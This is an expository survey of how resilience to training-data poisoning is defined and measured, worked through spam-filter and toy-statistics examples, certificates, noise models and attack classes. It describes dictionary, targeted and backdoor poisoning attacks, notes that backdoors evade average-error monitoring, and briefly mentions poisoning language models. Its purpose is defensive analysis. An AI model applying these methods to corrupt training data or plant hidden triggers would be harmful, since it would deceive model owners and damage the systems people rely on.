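# Defining resilience to data poisoning: proved limits on damage and measured robustness

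## What is a poisoning attack, and what would it mean to be resilient to one?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine-learning system learns from, to make the trained system work badly or do harm. It differs from an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and disguises an input to get it past a trained system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed soon after and are still the easiest examples to follow.

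### How a spam filter learns, and how it goes wrong

A spam filter starts from a training set, a collection of old emails each labelled "spam" or "legitimate". A program uses these emails to produce a model, which is a rule for labelling new emails. The "learner" is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model, including any data cleaning beforehand and any random choices.

The model's owner tests it on emails that were not in the training set. A loss is a score for one prediction, and it is higher when the prediction is worse. The test loss is the average loss over these new emails. In the simplest version, a mistake scores 1 and a correct answer scores 0, so the test loss is the share of emails that the filter gets wrong.

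The labels often come from the public. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Google's mail service relied heavily on users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Spammers can click these buttons too. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, they made at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

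In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues worked out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* what an attacker could do to SpamBayes, a popular filter at the time. The attacker could only send emails, all of which entered the training set labelled as spam. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score between 0 and 1, which is the share of spam emails containing the word divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate emails containing it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and "invoice" occurs in 50 of the legitimate emails and in no spam, so its score is 0. If the attacker then sends 101 emails containing "invoice", the word's share becomes 101/5,101 (about 2%) in spam and stays at 50/5,000 (1%) in legitimate email, so its score rises to 0.66.

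An attacker who includes a whole English dictionary in each email does this to nearly every ordinary word at once. In the experiments, 101 such emails, about 1% of the training messages, made the filter label so much legitimate mail "spam" or "unsure" that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

### What attackers want

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by their aim, and NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) use the same categories.

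An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the overall error. The dictionary attack is one: it makes the filter useless for everybody's mail.

A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on chosen inputs without changing its output on others. Nelson and colleagues also tested this kind of attack. In their example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam full of the competitor's company name, products and staff. When the attacker knew the wording of the target email well, the attack kept that email out of the inbox 90% of the time.

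A backdoor is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. The attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small share of the training images and labels them "parrot". The trained model then classifies dogs as parrots whenever the sticker is in the picture. Similarly, a spammer could get messages containing an odd phrase into a spam filter's training set, labelled "not spam", and then put the phrase in every later advertisement.

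An indiscriminate attack raises the ordinary test loss, which is why NIST considers such attacks usually detectable by routine monitoring. A successful backdoor barely changes the test loss, because ordinary test emails do not contain the trigger. Someone who measures only average error could therefore conclude that a backdoored filter is unharmed.

### The general form of a definition

To call a learner resilient is to say something about attacks that nobody has tried yet, so the definition needs a "for every" in it. Write A for the learner and D for the clean dataset, meaning the training set as it would have been without the attacker. A(D) is then the model that comes out of training on D, and L(A(D)) is its loss. Write T(D) for the attack class: the set of all datasets into which the attacker may turn D. The learner A is resilient at D, to the attack class T, with tolerance e, if

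L(A(D′)) − L(A(D)) ≤ e for every D′ in T(D).

D′ is the received dataset, on which the model is actually trained. The left-hand side is the degradation, meaning how much worse the model does after poisoning than it would have done without it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) sets up its certification problem in the same form, requiring that for every dataset in T(D), the model trained on it has some stated property. If that property is "a loss of at most L(A(D)) + e", the requirement is the same as the definition above.

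The formula leaves some terms unspecified, and two people can define them differently while both speaking of resilience. The most obvious of these terms is the attack class, which might contain every dataset that differs from D in at most 100 emails, or only those in which up to 100 labels have changed. The number 100 is the budget, and its unit also matters. In the spam experiments, a dictionary attack that made up 2% of the messages contained about seven times as many words as the whole original training set.

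The formula uses the model trained on the clean dataset as the baseline for comparison, which is a natural choice but not the only possible one. The measure L has to fit the aim of the attack. For an indiscriminate attack, L can be average error. For a targeted attack, L could be 1 if the competitor's bid ends up in the spam folder and 0 if it does not. For a backdoor attack, L could be the share of spam containing the trigger that reaches the inbox.

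When L is an error rate, it lies between 0 and 1, so every learner is resilient with tolerance e = 1, and a claim of resilience means nothing without a stated e. Even a learner with a small e can be useless. For example, one that ignores its training set and labels every email legitimate has a degradation of exactly 0 under any attack, but it filters no spam. Any claim about degradation should therefore be accompanied by the clean loss L(A(D)).

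The last slot is probability. Most learners make random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters and the order in which examples come up. Running such a learner twice on the same data may produce two different models, so "the loss of A(D′)" is not yet a definite number. Sosnin and colleagues fix the order, the starting values and the training settings in advance, so their guarantee is about a particular run. The alternatives are to average over the random choices or to require that the inequality hold with, say, 99% probability. The clean dataset can also be random. The definition of prediction stability in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) covers a randomised learner and a training sample drawn from a given distribution, whereas the definition above uses one fixed D. The guarantee also depends on whether the attacker sees the random choices before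 picking D′.

### One number, with a bound on each side

Once somebody has filled the slots, everything comes down to a single quantity, the worst-case degradation:

W = the largest value of L(A(D′)) − L(A(D)) over all D′ in T(D).

(If no largest value exists, W is the smallest number that no attack exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number.) The learner is resilient with tolerance e exactly when W ≤ e. Computing W by trying every attack is usually impractical. With 100 training examples and two possible labels, there are about 4 million ways to flip at most four labels and about 79 million ways to flip at most five, and each requires training the learner again. If the attacker can write arbitrary emails, there are far too many attacks to try.

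What people can do is close in on W from either side. An attack experiment picks one D′ from the class, trains on it and measures the degradation. Since W is the maximum, it is at least that large: the experiment gives a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no D′ in the class causes more than some amount u of degradation, under stated assumptions, and it gives an upper bound. So

degradation in the best attack found ≤ W ≤ u.

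An attack can refute a claim of resilience by finding one D′ with a degradation above e, but a failed attack cannot establish the claim. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) criticise the habit of testing a defence on a few known attacks, because the space of possible attacks is close to limitless and a defence that stops the known ones may still fail against a new one. Empirical robustness, meaning how well a learner does against the attacks that somebody actually ran, therefore concerns the left end of the chain. A proof that gives a large u cannot refute resilience, because the learner may be fragile or the proof may just be crude.

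### The mean and the median

A toy case shows all of this in numbers small enough to check by hand. The clean dataset consists of seven readings from a thermometer or some other instrument:

4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6.

The "model" is a single number that summarises the readings. One learner uses the mean and another uses the median, the middle value after sorting. Both give 5. The loss is the summary's distance from 5, so the clean loss is 0 for both learners and the degradation is how far the summary moves. The attacker may replace one reading with any value between 0 and 10.

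Replacing a reading x with a value x′ moves the mean by (x′ − x)/7. Every clean reading lies between 4 and 6 and every replacement between 0 and 10, so x′ and x differ by at most 6, and the mean moves by at most 6/7, about 0.86. This bound is a certificate, and it is exact because changing a 4 to a 10 moves the mean by exactly 6/7.

Suppose a tester does not know the proof and tries only the replacement value 7. The most damaging choice is to replace a 4, which moves the mean by 3/7, about 0.43. This result is a correct lower bound, but it is only half the worst case. Someone else might prove a limit using only the fact that all values lie between 0 and 10. Then x′ and x differ by at most 10, so the limit is 10/7, about 1.43. This certificate is also valid, but loose. Together, the two results show that W lies between 0.43 and 1.43.

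The median does not move. In sorted order the third, fourth and fifth readings are all 5, and replacing a single reading can shift the others by at most one place, so the fourth place still holds a 5. This is true even if readings can fall outside the range from 0 to 10, but the limit on damage to the mean depends on that range. Without it, an attacker who turns a 5 into 7,000,005 moves the mean by a million, and a large enough value would exceed any finite tolerance. Zhao (2026) writes more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence* that one far-away point can dominate an average, while the median reacts very little to a few extreme values.

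Whether the median is more resilient than the mean depends on the attack class. If the attacker can replace four of the seven readings, again with values within the range, four 10s move the median to 10, a degradation of 5, while the mean can move by at most 22/7, about 3.14.

### The same picture on real learners

For small enough learners, a computer can make the two bounds meet. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver then keeps track of the most damaging attack it has found so far and a proved limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from that attack equals the limit, the worst case is known exactly. On an artificial dataset of 100 training points, with a linear model on top of fixed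 features, the two bounds met within the one-hour time limit for up to five flipped labels. From six flips on, a gap remained, though the limit was still valid. On the same small problems, earlier methods of proof gave limits that were valid but too loose to guarantee a single correct test prediction.

Steinhardt and colleagues had produced such a pair of bounds for larger datasets, but their upper bounds are approximate. They hold if the training set is large enough for training and test loss to agree, and if the defence discards little that matters in the clean data. The defence removes every example that lies too far from the centre of its class, and the first version uses the true centres, which no real defender would know. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data. On two image datasets, one of handwritten ones and sevens and one of dogs and fish, none of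 their attacks raised the test error above 4%, and the upper bounds were 7% and 10%. On a set of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. That attack proves that the worst-case increase in error is at least 11 percentage points, however tight the upper bound is.

They then replaced the true centres with centres computed from the received data, as a real defender would have to. With the same 30% budget, an attacker could now shift the centres themselves and so get more harmful examples past the check, and the error on the ones and sevens rose to 40%. The earlier bound of 7% was still correct, but it applied only to the learner that used the true centres.

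## Which definitions of resilience are in use, and how do they differ?

Statisticians began defining resistance to bad data in the 1960s, when they were concerned with faulty measurements rather than attackers. Computer scientists studying learning theory added their own definitions from 1985, and research on poisoning has produced several more since 2017. The definitions differ in the class of attacks they consider, the baseline they use and how they measure damage, so a learner can satisfy one and fail another.

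### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace it to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971 on estimates of location, such as the mean and the median. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined it for a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size. David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave a simpler version for a single finite sample. In the notation of *Breakdown and Groups*, slightly simplified, the breakdown point of an estimator T at a sample x of n values is

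(1/n) × the smallest k for which the distance between T(x′) and T(x) has no upper limit,

where x′ ranges over all samples that differ from x in at most k values.

For the seven readings from before (4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6), the mean has a breakdown point of 1/7, because an attacker can move it anywhere by replacing one reading. If the attacker replaces three, four clean readings remain, and the median, or middle value, stays between 4 and 6. Replacing a fourth lets the attacker put the median anywhere, so the median's breakdown point is 4/7.

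A high breakdown point guarantees only that the damage stays finite. For example, suppose the readings are 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 and an attacker can replace one of them with any value from 0 to 100. Changing a 0 to 100 moves the median from 0 to 100, but no replacement moves the mean by more than 100/7, about 14. With a tolerance of 20, the mean is resilient to this attack class and the median is not, even though the median has the higher breakdown point.

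The definition also needs a measure of damage that can grow without limit. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so by this measure no classifier "breaks down", even if it gets every answer wrong.

### Huber's contamination model and the influence function

Huber's contamination model describes an attack on the source of the data. As Loh writes it, the data come from a distribution

F = (1 − p)F₀ + pH,

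where F₀ is the clean distribution, p is the contaminated share and H is any distribution at all. If the mean of F₀ is 0, the mean of F is p times the mean of H, which the attacker can make as large as they like.

The median is more robust. Let F₀ be the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The worst H puts all its mass far out on one side, which moves the median to the point m where (1 − p)F₀(m) = 1/2. This gives m = 0.14 for p = 10% and m = 0.97 for p = 40%, and m grows without limit as p approaches 50%.

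The influence function measures how fast such a shift begins. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Put all the contamination at a single value x, divide the resulting shift by p, and let p shrink to 0:

IF(x) = the limit, as p → 0, of [T((1 − p)F₀ + pδₓ) − T(F₀)] / p,

where δₓ is the distribution that always yields x. For the mean of the standard normal distribution, IF(x) = x, which has no upper limit. For the median it never exceeds about 1.25 in size. Multiplying 1.25 by p gives a predicted shift of 0.125 at 10% contamination, close to the true worst case of 0.14. At 40% the prediction is 0.50, about half the true value, and at 50% it is 0.63 when the true value is infinite.

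All three ideas describe one curve, which plots the worst shift of the estimate against p. Its slope at p = 0 is the largest value of the influence function, its height at each p is the worst-case degradation under Huber's model, and the breakdown point is the p at which the curve goes to infinity.

An estimator with a bounded influence function can still be severely damaged. The 5% trimmed mean, for example, has a bounded influence function because it drops the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of the values and averages the rest. If an attacker sets six of 100 readings to one million, the trimmed mean drops only five of them. The sixth stays among the 90 values being averaged and raises the result by about 11,000.

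### Malicious noise

Learning theory compares the trained model with the true labelling rule, rather than with the model trained on the clean dataset, as in the general definition given earlier. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning now known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. An unknown rule from a known class labels the examples, which come from an unknown distribution. For every rule in the class and every distribution, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a model that disagrees with the true rule on less than a share e of new examples.

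A year later Valiant added an attacker. Under malicious noise at rate p, the attacker gets an independent chance, with probability p, to replace each training example with any input and any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give the attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. The learner must still reach an error below e on clean new examples.

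Kearns and Li proved that this is impossible unless

p < e/(1 + e).

More data or computation does not overcome this limit, which applies to almost every class of rules. The proof uses two situations that produce the same training data but require different answers.

A simplified version with a spam filter goes as follows. One particular email makes up a share e of all mail. Two candidate rules agree about every other email, but one labels this email spam and the other labels it legitimate. Whenever the attacker gets to replace a training example, they insert this email with the wrong label. Each training example is then

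- the contested email with its true label, with probability (1 − p)e;
- the contested email with the false label, with probability p;
- some other email, correctly labelled, with probability (1 − p)(1 − e).

The first two probabilities are equal when p = e/(1 + e). At that rate the contested email appears as spam and as legitimate equally often, whichever rule is true. Any model that gives this email a fixed answer is wrong under one of the two rules, where its error is e. An attacker with a higher p can produce the same balance by sometimes submitting an honest example.

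When e is 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. At that limit, about 1,000 of 1,100 training emails are clean, and 100 of these are truthful copies of the contested email. The attacker's 100 false copies cancel them out. Kearns and Li use two contested inputs and separate sources of positive and negative examples, but the arithmetic is the same.

Learning can take a lot of data when the noise rate is just below the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when the gap Δ between the limit and the actual noise rate is small, the common strategy of choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements needs on the order of at least d·e/Δ² examples. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the rules in the class are. Halving the gap quadruples this requirement.

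A model that may answer at random can have a lower error than the argument above implies. If it calls the contested email spam half the time, its error is e/2 under either rule. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that learners can halve their error this way in general. The best possible error under malicious noise is about p/(1 − p) with fixed answers and half that with random ones.

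### Nasty noise

Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the attacker may replace. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) defines a "nasty" attacker, who sees the entire clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace. This attacker can therefore remove the clean examples that would have helped the learner. The number of replacements still follows the binomial distribution with rate p, as under malicious noise.

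Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner can achieve an error below 2p for any non-trivial class of rules. If the contested email from the earlier example makes up 200 of 1,000 training emails, an attacker who can replace 10% of the training set (p = 0.1) can flip the labels on 100 of the 200 copies, leaving 100 marked spam and 100 marked legitimate. A model that always gives this email the same answer then has an error of 20% under one of the two rules. The best achievable error under malicious noise at the same rate is about 11%.

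Like the malicious limit, the 2p limit assumes fixed answers. Blanc found that when answers can be random, the optimal error is 1.5p if the learner must work for every distribution, and p if it knows the distribution of the inputs. A large enough sample of unlabelled inputs can replace that knowledge if the attacker has not tampered with the sample.

For learners that must run in a reasonable time, the difference between the two kinds of noise can be much larger. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first considers learners that must work for every distribution. In that setting, an efficient learner for malicious noise can be converted into one for nasty noise at the same noise rate p, but its error rises from t to about t(1 − p) + p. At p = 10%, an error of 11% becomes about 20%.

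If the learner only has to work on one known distribution, no such conversion exists in general. For any factor r, Blanc and colleagues constructed a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

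The construction stores an encoded secret key in the labels of some examples. Without the key, the labels of the remaining examples look random. A malicious attacker controls only a random selection of examples, so it can insert a false copy of a key example but cannot remove the true copies outside that selection. When copies contradict each other, the learner treats that bit of the key as missing and fills it in with an error-correcting code. A nasty attacker replaces the true copies too, so no contradiction remains. Because the encoded key is mostly zeros, this attacker can change all the ones to zeros, which leaves no information about the key in the training set.

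### Average error and damage to chosen inputs

Definitions based on malicious and nasty noise both use average error, which is a poor measure for targeted attacks. Suppose a filter is tested on 10,000 emails, and an attack makes ten correct predictions wrong and changes no others. The error rises by 0.1 percentage points. A definition that uses average error with a tolerance of half a percentage point counts the filter as resilient to this attack. But if those ten emails were the ones the attacker wanted to block, the attack success rate is 100%.

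A proved limit on the average test loss would have to be extremely tight to rule out such an attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang obtained a limit of 7% for one of their image datasets, which would still allow 700 errors among 10,000 test inputs, and the attacker may be able to choose which inputs are misclassified.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define a measure for this situation. They let the attacker choose a new attack for every test input. The difference from worst-case average error lies in the order of two operations:

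worst-case average error = the maximum, over D′ in T(D), of the average error over test inputs;

targeted-poisoning risk = the average, over test inputs, of the maximum error over D′ in T(D).

The targeted-poisoning risk is never smaller than the worst-case average error, because a separate attack on each input can do at least as much harm as one attack on all of them. It can be much larger. Suppose the clean model makes no mistakes on the 10,000 emails, which are divided into 1,000 groups of ten, and the attack class contains one attack for each group, which flips the predictions on that group only. The worst-case average error is 0.1%, because any one attack flips only ten predictions. The targeted-poisoning risk is 100%, because every email has an attack that flips its prediction.

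Simple classifiers can have nearly as large a gap. Gao and colleagues studied half-spaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary through the origin, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In high dimensions, almost all points on a sphere lie very close to any such boundary. The attacker can therefore pick nearly any test input, choose a boundary tilted just past it, and flip the labels of all training examples in the thin wedge between the two boundaries. The learner then fits the tilted boundary and misclassifies the chosen input.

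Their theorem implies that, with a million dimensions and a large enough training set, flipping 2% of the labels raises the targeted-poisoning risk to at least 99% for every learner that outputs half-spaces and learns them well from clean data. One such learner picks the half-space that disagrees with the fewest training labels. With enough data, its average error is at most about 4% under nasty noise at a rate of 2%. It therefore meets a definition of resilience that allows 5% average error, despite its targeted-poisoning risk of at least 99%.

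### Risk and robustness

Risk measures how many test inputs an attacker with a fixed budget can make the model get wrong. Gao and colleagues also define robustness, the smallest budget an attacker needs to make the prediction on a given test input wrong. Robustness is 0 if the prediction is already wrong.

The nearest-neighbour learner, which labels an input by majority vote among the K most similar training examples, has an exact formula for this number. It is half the correct label's lead over the runner-up, rounded up. If 11 of 15 neighbours of an image correctly vote "seven" and four vote "one", the lead is 7 and the attacker needs four replacements. Gao and colleagues applied the formula to a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. With a large K, the learner still classified about 80% of the test images correctly when the attacker could choose a different set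 of 100 training examples to replace for each test image. Because the formula is exact, this figure is the accuracy under the worst possible replacements, not just under one particular attack.

The risk at every budget and the distribution of robustness across test inputs contain the same information, because the risk at budget b is the share of test inputs whose robustness is at most b. Suppose five emails have robustness 0, 2, 3, 3 and 7. At a budget of 2, the attacker can spoil two of the five, so the risk is 40%. The average robustness is 3. Adding the shares of emails that survive at budgets 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the same number (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3).

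Average robustness alone can be misleading. If the five values were 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96, the average would be 20, but a single replacement could spoil any one of the first four emails.

By default, Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learner's random choices. They also define a weaker attack, in which the learner makes fresh random choices after the attacker has finished. For example, suppose a learner draws 100 examples at random from a training set of one million and trains only on those. An attacker who can replace 100 examples without knowing which ones the learner will draw has at most a 1% chance of getting any of them drawn (100 × 100/1,000,000). An attacker who knows the draw can replace all 100 examples in it and control the training entirely.

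### Unchanged predictions and correct predictions

Many certificates for single inputs do not mention the true label at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), whom Gao and colleagues credit with introducing certificates for single predictions under poisoning, guarantee that the prediction stays the same. In the notation used so far, the prediction for an input x is unchanged if

A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x) for every D′ in T(D).

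A model's owner can use such a certificate on new inputs whose true labels are unknown. But it measures whether poisoning changes predictions, which is different from whether it reduces accuracy. Suppose a clean two-label model is wrong on 5% of inputs and the poisoned model is wrong on a different 5%. The error rate is still 5%, but 10% of the predictions have changed.

Conversely, a prediction can be wrong but perfectly stable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learner that labels everything negative, like the earlier filter that calls every email legitimate. This learner has a valid certificate in Gao and colleagues' sense for any budget.

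Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "robustly-reliable" learner, which outputs a label y and a level r for each input. The label must be correct whenever two conditions hold:

- the true rule belongs to a stated class H;
- the attacker has corrupted at most a share r of the training set.

The always-negative learner fails this definition if it attaches any level of 0 or more to its answers, unless the all-negative rule is the only one in H.

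To meet the definition, a learner can consider every rule in H that makes at most k errors on the received dataset. If the attacker has replaced at most k examples, the true rule is among them, because it makes no errors on the clean dataset and so at most k on the received one. If all these rules give x the same label, that label must be correct.

Suppose H contains the rule "spam if the email has more than t links" for every whole number t. The received dataset has ten emails with 1 to 10 links. Those with up to 5 links are labeled legitimate and the others spam. If the attacker has replaced at most one email, the true t must be 4, 5 or 6, because every other value produces at least two errors. All three rules label an email with 4 links or fewer legitimate and one with 7 or more spam. They disagree about emails with 5 or 6 links, so the learner cannot guarantee any label there. For an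 email with 3 links, the label "legitimate" is correct even if the attacker has replaced two of the ten emails, since every rule that labels it spam makes at least three errors.

Unlike a certificate of stability, this guarantee holds only if some rule in H is always right. If some spammers send messages with only one link, no rule in H is right about all mail, and the learner may confidently mislabel such a message even without poisoning. Balcan and colleagues extend their definition to cases in which no rule in H is perfect, but the guarantee is weaker. A confident prediction can then be wrong, but only if every low-error rule in H makes the same mistake.

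A learner may also attach a negative level to a label, which means it gives no guarantee for that label. A learner that always did this would satisfy the definition but be useless, so Balcan and colleagues also measure the share of inputs for which the level stays at r or higher under every attack within the budget. On other inputs, an attacker may be able to turn a confident answer into an unconfident one. Language models can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so definitions for them must also specify what counts as "unchanged" and "correct".

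### Two other uses of the word

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant apply the word "resilience" to a set of points, not to a learner. A set is resilient if deleting any small share of it barely moves its mean. For example, deleting any one of the seven instrument readings moves their mean by at most 1/6. Resilience helps with poisoned data because any two large resilient subsets of the same dataset must overlap, and the mean of the overlap is close to the mean of each. If the clean data is one such subset, the mean of any other is a good estimate of the clean mean.

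"Byzantine resilience" comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine machine is one that may behave in any way. In distributed training, many machines compute proposed changes to a shared model, and a server combines them. The server's method is Byzantine-resilient if the combined change still points in roughly the right direction when up to a stated number of machines send arbitrary messages. A machine with poisoned data is a special case of a Byzantine machine, which can also send messages that no dataset would produce and adapt them during training.

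### The definitions side by side

In the table, "any stated class" means that the definition leaves the attack class for its user to fill in.

| Definition | Attacks | Baseline | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown point | Replace up to k of n values with anything | Estimate from the clean sample | The shift has a finite upper limit |
| Bounded influence function | Add a vanishingly small share of data at one value | Estimate from the clean distribution | The shift per unit of contamination has an upper limit |
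| Huber's contamination model | Mix a share p of any distribution into the source | Clean distribution | Left open; often a limit on the shift |
| Learning under malicious noise | Replace each example with probability p, as chance decides | True rule | Average error below e, with high probability |
| Learning under nasty noise | Replace examples of the attacker's choice, at rate p | True rule | Average error below e, with high probability |
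| Bounded worst-case test loss | Any stated class | None; the limit is on the loss itself | Average loss at most u under every attack |
| Targeted-poisoning risk | Any stated class, with a separate attack for each input | True label | At most a share e of inputs open to a successful attack |
| Targeted-poisoning robustness | Any stated class, with a growing budget | True label | No successful attack on the input below budget b |
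| Unchanged prediction | Any stated class | Prediction of the clean model | Same label under every attack |
| Robustly-reliable prediction | Corrupt up to a share r of the examples | True rule, which must belong to H | Every label with level r or higher is correct |
| Resilient set of points | Delete any small share of the set | Mean of the whole set | The mean moves by at most a stated distance |
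| Byzantine resilience | Send arbitrary messages from up to f machines | Change proposed by the honest machines | The combined change keeps roughly the right direction |

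## Which attacks must a definition cover?

Several of the definitions above work with any attack class, so anyone using them has to choose a class. An attack class specifies what the attacker may do to the data, how much of it they may change, what they know and when they act. A guarantee for one class can fail under another that looks very similar.

### Adding, removing, replacing and relabelling

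Gao and colleagues name five attack classes, each with a budget of b examples. To see how much the operation matters, consider a filter whose only rule is to block any email containing a phrase that occurs in at least five of the spam emails in its training set. The clean dataset D has ten spam emails that mention an "unpaid toll" and 50 legitimate emails with the word "invoice", which no spam email contains. The last two columns give the smallest budget an attacker needs to get the toll scam past the filter or to make the filter block invoices.

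| Class | Condition on the received dataset D′ | Let the toll scam through | Block "invoice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add_b | All of D, plus at most b new examples | Impossible | 5 |
| Rem_b | D with at most b examples missing | 6 | Impossible |
| AddRem_b | At most b examples missing and at most b new ones | 6 | 5 |
| Rep_b | Same size as D, with at most b examples replaced | 6 | 5 |
| Flip_b | D with at most b labels changed | 6 | 5 |

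The filter never lets the toll scam through, however many emails an attacker adds. The filter's owner could prove and advertise this. But the guarantee fails if spammers can click "Not Spam" on six of the ten toll emails, because that changes labels instead of adding emails.

Some guarantees against one class of attack also cover others. Changing a label is one way of replacing an example, so a guarantee for Rep_b also covers Flip_b, and a guarantee for AddRem_b covers all five classes. The number of changes covered, however, depends on how the budget is counted. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, describe the usual convention as counting insertions plus removals. One replacement then uses two units, so a certificate for a budget of ten covers only five replacements.

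Adding and removing data also differ in theory. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) studies learners that use samples to estimate an unknown probability distribution from a known class. The paper gives a general method for turning any learner that works on clean samples into one that copes with added contamination. No such method exists for removal, because some classes are learnable from clean samples but not after an attacker has removed a share of the distribution.

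With some learners, an attacker who can only add examples can imitate one who removes them. Suppose a learner ignores contradictory pairs, such as the same email labelled once as spam and once as legitimate. Adding a falsely labelled copy of a clean email then has the same effect as deleting the original. Blanc and colleagues proved that if an efficient learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate p, there is an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any fixed rate below p/2. The factor of two makes sense because replacing an example takes two additions, one to cancel the old example and one to insert the new one.

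Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe all these classes by assigning a weight to turning any example x into any example y. The attacker's changes may have a total weight of at most 1 per example on average. If every change has weight 100, the attacker can replace 1% of the data. Giving infinite weight to any change to the input allows only label flips. For removal, the only change with a finite weight is turning an example into a blank.

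### Small changes and correct labels

An attacker may also be limited to small changes, such as altering an image's pixels too little for anyone to notice. In the bounded model of Sosnin and colleagues, the attacker can modify up to n examples, moving each feature by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ε = 0 restricts the attacker to changing labels, and ν = 0 to changing features. In their unbounded model, the attacker can replace up to n examples with any points in a fixed region, such as all images with valid pixel values.

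A guarantee against arbitrary changes to a few examples does not cover small changes to many. The median of the seven instrument readings used earlier (4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6) stays at 5 if an attacker replaces any one of them, but moves to 6 if the attacker raises all seven by 1.

The order of the examples can matter too. Sosnin and colleagues assume that a poisoned example stays in the place of the one it replaces, whereas Gao and colleagues let the attacker rearrange the whole dataset. Suppose a learner starts at the first of the seven readings and moves halfway towards each later one. The first reading then has a weight of 1/64 in the result, and the last has 1/2. An attacker who can only raise the first reading by 6 moves the result by about 0.09. If the attacker could put the same false reading last, it would contribute 3 more to the result than an honest reading there.

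Even correctly labelled examples can do damage. Suppose that emails with more than 6 links are spam. In the clean dataset, legitimate emails have up to 3 links and spam emails have 10 or more. The learner puts its cutoff halfway between 3 and 10, at 6.5, so it correctly labels an email with 7 links as spam. An attacker then adds one correctly labelled legitimate email with 6 links. The cutoff moves to 8, and the email with 7 links reaches the inbox. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the attacker's emails were also correctly labelled, as spam. Correcting every wrong label would not have stopped either attack.

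### Counts, fractions and tokens

In a training set of 10,000 examples, a limit of 100 poisoned examples is the same as a limit of 1%. In a training set of 10 million, 1% is 100,000 examples, and a proof for 100 examples covers only 0.001%. The right unit depends on how the attacker works. Someone who writes every poisoned email by hand can produce a roughly fixed number, while someone who controls 1% of the websites that a company crawls will supply more poison when the company crawls more pages. For large language models, experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

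Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small share of the documents can contain a large share of the tokens, as with the long dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes.

A limit on the number of examples per user also fails if one attacker can pose as many users. Wang and Feizi point out that an attacker can often easily post more poisoned data, so they propose measuring the attacker's budget in time instead.

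### Time as a budget

Wang and Feizi give every example a date on which it became available and define two quantities:

earliness = end of data collection − date of the earliest poisoned example + 1;

duration = date of the latest poisoned example − date of the earliest one + 1.

Examples the attacker removed count as poisoned here. If a company collects data from January to December and the attacker is active from August to October, the earliness is 12 − 8 + 1 = 5 months and the duration is 10 − 8 + 1 = 3 months. Within those months, the attacker may insert or remove any number of examples.

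A simple defence uses such a limit by training a separate model on each month's data and having the latest 24 models vote. An attack with an earliness of seven months can affect only the latest seven models. Suppose 20 models label a headline "politics" and four label it "travel". If the attacker changes seven votes from "politics" to "travel", "politics" still wins by 13 to 11. An attack that lasted seven months but ended earlier can also affect only seven models. If each model trained on three months of data, however, that attack could affect 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 models, and "travel" could win by 13 to 11.

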